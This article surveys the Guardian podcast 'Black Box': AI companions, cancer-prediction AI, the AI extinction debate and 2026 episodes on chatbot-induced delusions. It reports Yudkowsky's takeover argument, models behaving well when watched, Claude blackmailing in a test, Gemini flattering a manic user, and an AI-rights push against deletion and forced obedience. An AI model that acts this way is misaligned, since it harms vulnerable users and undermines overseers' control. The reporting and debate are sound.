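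In experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to different activities and measured their loneliness before and after. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the conversations caused the improvement. But the conversations were short, and the longest experiment lasted a week.

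*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two chatbot voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

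The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, and this result got the most attention. But people decided for themselves how long to talk, so the trial can't show whether heavy use caused these outcomes or lonely people talked more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it also can't show how they would have felt without one. The results may not apply to a companion like Noah, because ChatGPT is a general assistant.

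The two experiments are compatible. Talking to an AI companion can make someone less lonely that night and still, over months, take up time they might have spent on a friendship. Nobody has yet run the trial that would settle the question, by giving some people a companion for a year or more and others none.

### Episode 4: Lee and Yokie Johnson

Lee Johnson is a chef in Montana. He met his wife Yokie, who is from Malaysia, when they were both at university there. In 2017 she noticed something odd on her breast. Yellowstone Valley Woman's *Blossoming under big sky* recounts that she put off a mammogram for months because she was under 40 and her insurance would not pay for it. A biopsy then found a tumour. She had a double mastectomy and chemotherapy, and Lee gave up his job to make sure she got to her appointments. The cancer later came back, and by the time of the events in the podcast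 it was at stage four, meaning it had spread to other parts of the body.

The Johnsons are Buddhists, and they wanted to know how Yokie could ensure her rebirth. Their doctors and nurses were helpful and worked hard but could not give them spiritual support, according to Newstex. Lee asked the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It offered to help and expressed concern about Lee's mental health. Its answers about the afterlife reassured them both.

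In her Irish Times review, Fiona McCann points out that Bing was the first to ask Lee how he was doing, and she hears the story as partly one of human failure. Yokie had a devoted husband and good medical staff, but it seems nobody had the job of looking after Lee, and a Buddhist teacher may be hard to find in rural Montana. A hospital could help with the lack of support without AI, by having someone ask people in Lee's position how they are doing.

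No one can test whether Bing's answer about rebirth was right, though a Buddhist teacher could say whether it matched the tradition. A priest reviewing the episode for Church Times' *Podcast review* (2025) wondered whether AI had become a "pop-up priest", available at all hours and with endless simulated patience. That availability is an advantage at three in the morning, but a teacher who knew the couple could have come back the next week and might have noticed if Lee was getting worse.

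When Yokie's cancer returned, she decided to open their restaurant, MontAsia, all year round. She told KPAX, in *Couple brings unique eatery to small Montana community*, that she didn't know how many years she had left and wanted to spend them with her family. Lee was a semi-finalist in 2024 for a James Beard Award, a leading American prize for chefs. About six years after her treatment began, Yokie was still having it and was running the dining room.

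### Regina Barzilay's system for predicting breast cancer

The second half of the episode is about Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT who had breast cancer in 2014. She and her colleagues built Mirai, which estimates the chance that a woman will be diagnosed with cancer in the next five years, including from a tumour that may not exist yet. The Guardian describes Mirai as able to "detect the disease years before a human", but detection means finding a tumour that is already there.

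Mirai takes in the four X-ray images of a standard mammogram, two of each breast. It can also use facts such as age and family history, and estimates them from the images if they are missing. It then estimates the risk of breast cancer within one, two, three, four and five years. Each further year can only add to the risk, so the five-year figure is never lower than the one-year figure. The researchers trained Mirai on old mammograms from women whose later health they knew, adjusting its weights until the predictions fitted what had happened.

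Yala, Barzilay and colleagues tested Mirai in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* (2021). Among women at one Boston hospital who developed cancer within five years, Mirai had put 41.5% in the high-risk group, compared with 22.9% for a standard questionnaire-based method. This is a big improvement, but Mirai still left more than half of these women out of the high-risk group.

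A second study covered 62,185 patients at seven hospitals in the United States, Israel, Sweden, Taiwan and Brazil. The researchers compared pairs of women and measured how often Mirai had given the higher risk score to the one who got cancer sooner. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Mirai scored between 0.75 and 0.84. It did as well abroad as in Boston, which is encouraging because medical AI often performs worse at hospitals other than the one where it was trained.

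A good ranking can still leave each woman with a lot of uncertainty. If Mirai correctly gives 100 women a five-year risk of 5%, about 95 of them will not get breast cancer in that time. A high score is a reason for more frequent scans or an MRI, which cost money and can cause false alarms. Both studies used old mammograms, so they show that Mirai predicts well, but not that women live longer if doctors act on its scores.

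Mirai still appears to be a research tool in 2026, but in 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a similar product, Clairity Breast, which also predicts five-year risk from a mammogram. Connie Lehman, a radiologist who had worked on Mirai, founded the company that makes Clairity Breast. Neither system would have helped Yokie Johnson in 2017, since both need the mammogram that her insurance wouldn't cover.

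### Finding cancers that are already there

The evidence on detection is stronger, because researchers in Sweden have tested AI in breast screening in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in much of Europe. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one read the rest.

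Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and there were no more false alarms. The percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the "interval" cancers, which come to light before the next screening. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had about 6.4 cancers found at screening and 1.55 interval cancers:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%.

In the group screened without AI, radiologists found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and there were about 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000. So AI helped radiologists find about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, a 12% drop that could have been due to chance. The next screening would probably have caught some of the extra cancers, and finding those early may well save lives. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case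 the women had treatment they didn't need. Following both groups through later rounds of screening should help show how many there were of each.

The benefit to radiologists is clearer. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the number of readings by 44%, and many countries don't have enough people to do them.

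## The extinction episode, the reviews and the 2026 series on chatbots

Episode 6, "Shut it down?", is about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It contrasts the view that humanity may be doomed with the view that such fears are an overreaction.

The episode opens with Geoffrey Hinton's alarm that PaLM, a language model built by Google, could explain jokes. Explaining a pun requires spelling out a second meaning that the joke only hints at. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He also worried about copying, because networks with identical weights can learn from different data and then pool the changes. A thousand copies can each train on different material and all gain what the others learned, while people have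 to teach one another in sentences.

### Yudkowsky's argument

According to the episode summary on Chartable, a podcast directory, Eliezer Yudkowsky has been trying to warn the world for decades and people are finally listening. Yudkowsky is a self-taught American researcher. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first because he wanted to build superhuman AI quickly. He changed his mind within a few years. His argument, which he set out in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) and in many interviews, goes roughly like this:

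1. Nobody designs a modern AI system's goals. They come out of training, and developers can't read them off the weights. Nate Soares, the institute's president, makes the same point in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), where he discusses AI that people have "grown" rather than "crafted".
2. What the system ends up pursuing will therefore differ from what its developers wanted. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and produced people who love sugar and use contraception.
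3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without anyone able to switch the system off. It doesn't need to hate people to harm them.
4. A system much smarter than people would win a conflict with them. Yudkowsky can't say how, just as a weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves but can predict who will win.
5. Engineers normally learn from failures. If the first system powerful enough to kill everyone has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to fix the next one.

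He didn't think the chatbots of early 2023 were that system. In *Full Transcript: Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Bankless podcast*, he said the latest one could not end the world alone, but that some of the money pouring into the field would probably "end up actually accomplishing something".

The episode's title echoes an article he wrote for *Time* in March 2023, after other researchers had called for a six-month pause. He thought six months was far too short, because he did not expect anyone to solve the problem of an AI system's goals within a few years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. He would allow AI trained only on biology, and hoped people would use the time to make humans more intelligent and so more likely to solve the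 problem.

The second step relies heavily on the comparison with evolution, which had no foresight, whereas developers can choose the training data, test the result and retrain it. The fifth step assumes that weaker systems won't give useful warnings. Yudkowsky replies that a system may behave well while it is weak or detects that someone is watching, and there is now some evidence for this. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude misbehaved only after researchers had removed its recognition that the scenario was fake. This doesn't show that Claude had a long-term plan of its own.

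Small disagreements about the steps add up. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of catastrophe at about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 30% for each step, the chance is about 0.2%. Yudkowsky distrusts such calculations. He thinks people underestimate the probability of the later steps even after granting the earlier ones, and forget that there may be other routes to the same disaster.

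### The case that this is an overreaction

The summary names only Yudkowsky. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has since made one of the most careful cases against his position. Narayanan debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, in Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), released eight months after the episode. He set out his own view at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay written with Sayash Kapoor.

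Narayanan and Kapoor think intelligence turns into power less easily than Yudkowsky believes. An AI system can do only what people and institutions let it do, and they usually expand its permissions slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A system that followed its instructions in a disastrously literal way would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. Safety can also come from outside the AI system. A model asked to write a marketing email can't tell whether the sender is a fraudster, but email filters can still catch the fraud.

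They also think a ban would be dangerous, because governments would have to watch everyone with powerful computers and control of AI would pass to very few people. They would rather make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

Much of the dispute depends on whether people will be careful about what they hand over to AI. Episode 5 is a bad sign, because Detroit's police acted on a search result that came with a warning not to rely on it. But the case also fits Narayanan's view, since the harm was limited and a lawsuit led to better rules. Yudkowsky would answer that no one will be able to sue after step five. Narayanan's remedies have time to work if AI improves gradually and its failures stay visible, but not if a system can hide its failures until it is very powerful.

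Some critics object to the whole subject. In Tech Won't Save Us' *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio argues that stories of all-powerful AI, and the regulations tech companies propose in response, get in the way of dealing with the harm generative AI already does. What happened to the girls in Almendralejo is a good reason to take this seriously. But a danger can be real even if companies benefit from talk of it. The argument is also weaker against Yudkowsky, because he wants the companies to stop, which would hardly serve their interests.

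In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presented the argument to general readers and called for an international treaty. They suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. When Yudkowsky discussed the book on The Ezra Klein Show, he was asked why he had not persuaded more people. AI has improved very quickly since then, which makes it harder to dismiss step four as science fiction but has less bearing on step two.

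Hinton has moved closer to Yudkowsky without sharing his near-certainty. In December 2024 he estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. He says nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligent system under control.

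### Reviews, ratings and awards

Few critics reviewed the first series in full. The most substantial newspaper review is Fiona McCann's in The Irish Times. She wrote that the series would leave listeners unable to sit comfortably again, and praised Safi's research and storytelling. After five episodes, she thought the villains "may not be the evil machines but the humans" who misuse them, or use them to cut corners and excuse human failures. That is a fair view of ClothOff and the Detroit police, but she had not yet heard episode 6, the only one in which the machines themselves might be the danger.

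Newstex, a company blog, also reviewed the series at length and liked that it gave no easy answers, but it too left out episode 6. The other reviews are short. Church Times covered the series in a round-up of five podcasts more than a year after it came out, and said that Hinton's digital imitation of the brain had become as mysterious as the brain itself. The critic Evie Ashton discussed the series on Radio New Zealand (RNZ), in *Podcast Critic* (2024). RNZ illustrated the item with a picture of AI controlling the world, although that image fits only one of the six episodes.

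Podcast Rex, a podcast news site, called the series "essential" because people had not stopped to ask whether the spread of AI was a good thing. Suji Owen of the South China Morning Post recommended it as one of five podcasts in *Are we ready for the repercussions of AI?*. She found the shows easy to follow because they told human stories, and they led her to spend part of the week trying the paid version of Replika.

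The series averaged 4.8 out of 5 stars across 1,180 ratings on Chartable. Most people who dislike a podcast stop listening without rating it, so this shows only that the series had many keen fans. In the most useful listener review, *Room for improvement*, EndGeneralConsignSet (2024) complained that episode 1 covered familiar history, buried the story under science-fiction music and sound effects, and used too little of what was clearly a good interview with Hinton. The day after the prologue came out, another listener gave up because its "young protagonist" said she was still sheltering from Covid. She was presumably Hannah, and sheltering may help explain why she was so isolated.

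Apple Podcasts reportedly chose the series as one of its favourites of 2024. According to Podcast Rex, which doesn't name the episode, the series was also nominated for best factual single episode at the ARIAS, the UK's audio and radio awards. These were probably the 2025 awards, because another nominee that year, *Kill List*, came out in October 2024. One of its rivals was the BBC's *Degraded by Deepfakes*. The Guardian's announcement of the second series doesn't mention an award, which suggests that *Black Box* did not win.

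### Black Box: The Chatbots

All six episodes of the second series came out on the afternoon of 3 September 2026. They run for about four and a half hours in total, slightly longer than the first series. The table is based on the Guardian's episode notes.

| Episode | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spirals | People who believe that a chatbot has helped them make a great discovery, or has woken up |
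| 2 | 14 days | Jon Ganz and Google's chatbot, Gemini |
| 3 | Happy Accident | The history of chatbots and why they draw people in |
| 4 | Life Raft | A woman struggling to leave a relationship and a man desperate to stop drinking |
| 5 | The Line | Five stories about how far to rely on a chatbot |
| 6 | What I Saw at the Double Six Ranch | Michael Samadi's campaign for the welfare of AI systems |

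Safi began by asking why chatbots were leading some people into strange beliefs, and decided this was part of something bigger. He said in InPublishing's *The Guardian confirms new season of Black Box* that chatbots were, by one measure, the biggest provider of mental health advice in the United States. He also cited a survey in which two-thirds of young British people took emotional problems to a chatbot before talking to a person.

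The first series had to explain a new technology in nearly every episode, and it covered subjects as different as a cancer-detection system and a wrongful arrest. The second has a narrower range, which leaves room to explore why similar products help one person and harm another. That question is harder, and probably more useful now that more than a billion people use these products. No full review of the second series seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

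### What "AI psychosis" means

AI psychosis is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for delusions that develop or deepen in long conversations with a chatbot. Researchers at King's College London and elsewhere examined 17 cases reported in the media. The lead author, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, described the effect as "a sort of echo chamber for one" in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*.

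The way chatbots work helps explain this. Each time a user sends a message, the program gives the model the conversation so far, including the model's own replies. If those replies called an idea brilliant, the model is likely to keep calling it brilliant. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like agreement. According to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that their replies have become absurd.

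That article is about Allan Brooks, a Canadian who became convinced over three weeks of talking to ChatGPT that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He finally described the discovery to Gemini, which had not been influenced by the earlier conversation and replied that the discovery was almost certainly not real.

It is much less clear how often chatbots cause psychosis. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient whose psychosis was new, but point out that in many reported cases the chatbot may have worsened an existing illness. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 0.07%, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Pulitzer Center. Some of them would have been ill anyway, but we can't tell how many from this estimate.

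Companies can make their chatbots' replies safer, whatever the cause of a user's illness. In April 2026, researchers in New York and London had five models talk to a simulated user who showed signs of delusion, and some models were considerably safer than others, 404 Media reported.

### Jon Ganz and Gemini

Jon Ganz was 49 and lived in Richmond, Virginia, with his wife, Rachel. At 19, during what Rachel described as a bad LSD trip, he had killed his father and badly injured his mother. He spent more than two decades in prison, where he gave up drugs and learned to code. His mother forgave him. Rolling Stone India's *He Grew Obsessed With an AI Chatbot* (2025) describes him as a capable and generous man who had rebuilt his life and felt he owed the world something for what he had done.

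On 23 March 2025 a notification on his phone suggested he try Gemini. He asked it about careers, money and diet. When Rachel sent him a link about chatbots making things up, he was hurt and stopped discussing it with her. Within two weeks he was staying up all night with Gemini, and believed he was close to curing cancer and had made the AI conscious. He told it he loved it, and in one exchange it replied that it loved him deeply too.

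The couple drove to Missouri in early April, planning to look for a new home. On 5 April, 14 days after the notification (counting both dates), Jon became convinced that a catastrophic flood was coming and left to rescue relatives. Parts of the region were flooding, but not the part of Mississippi where he was heading first. He called a crisis line that afternoon. Sheriff's deputies in one county helped him when his car got stuck in mud, and their sheriff later said Jon had not seemed confused. In another county, a deputy told Rachel that her husband did not count as endangered because he was eating and washing. Police found the car beside a river the next morning with his phone, wallet and shoes inside. He was still missing in April 2026, when The Charley Project, a database of missing people, last updated his entry. Rachel believes he is probably dead.

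Gemini can't have caused all of this. Jon told it about an earlier "trance-like, manic state" in which he had stopped eating and drinking water. Rachel thinks this happened in December 2024 and January 2025, before he had used Gemini. He was also sleeping badly and using a lot of cannabis, though no doctor had diagnosed him with a mental illness. But Gemini responded to his account by thanking him for a "deeply personal and powerful narrative" and praising its potential, rather than asking whether he was eating now, as a worried friend would have.

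Google told Rolling Stone that Gemini follows instructions as well as it can, but that the company trains it to recommend professional help when people ask about their health or seek help. Google also said it consults medical experts and keeps strengthening these safeguards. But someone in Jon's position may not think he needs help. He was telling Gemini about revelations, and a safeguard that depends on a request could easily miss that.

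Google faces a lawsuit over another man, Jonathan Gavalas of Florida, who died by suicide at 36. His father alleges that Gemini drew him into a delusional world and guided him on a mission to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport, according to O'Brien's *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (2026). Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. It says Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis line several times, including in one of their last conversations, according to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can give someone a crisis number and then return to the delusional story.

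### From the first chatbot to a ranch in Texas

Episode 3 goes back to the first chatbot, usually taken to be ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by finding key phrases and turning them into questions. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum was disturbed when his secretary, who knew the program understood nothing, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. According to the Guardian's notes, the episode then turns to the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and cites Amelia Miller's interviews with people who build and sell AI.

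Episodes 4 and 5 are about people who use chatbots for comfort and advice, or to draft an awkward message. Episode 4 tells the story of a man who turned to a chatbot to stop drinking, and the Guardian sensibly lists phone numbers for addiction services in the episode notes.

The series ends in rural Texas with Michael Samadi, a millionaire businessman who wants a civil rights movement for AI systems. He called his chatbot Maya "darling" and it called him "sugar" before they began to talk about AI welfare. Those conversations led to the United Foundation of AI Rights, which describes itself as led by AI and wants to protect chatbots from deletion and forced obedience. The group does not claim that all AI systems are conscious. Briefly's *Can AIs suffer?* quotes Maya telling the Guardian that the group stands watch "just in case one of us is".

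This is an awkward subject for a series that begins with people who think their chatbots have become conscious. Samadi's position is more cautious than theirs, because a person can want to avoid harming conscious machines without being sure that any exist. Maya's own words can't settle whether Maya is conscious, because a chatbot that has learned from human writing can plead not to be deleted whether or not it feels anything.
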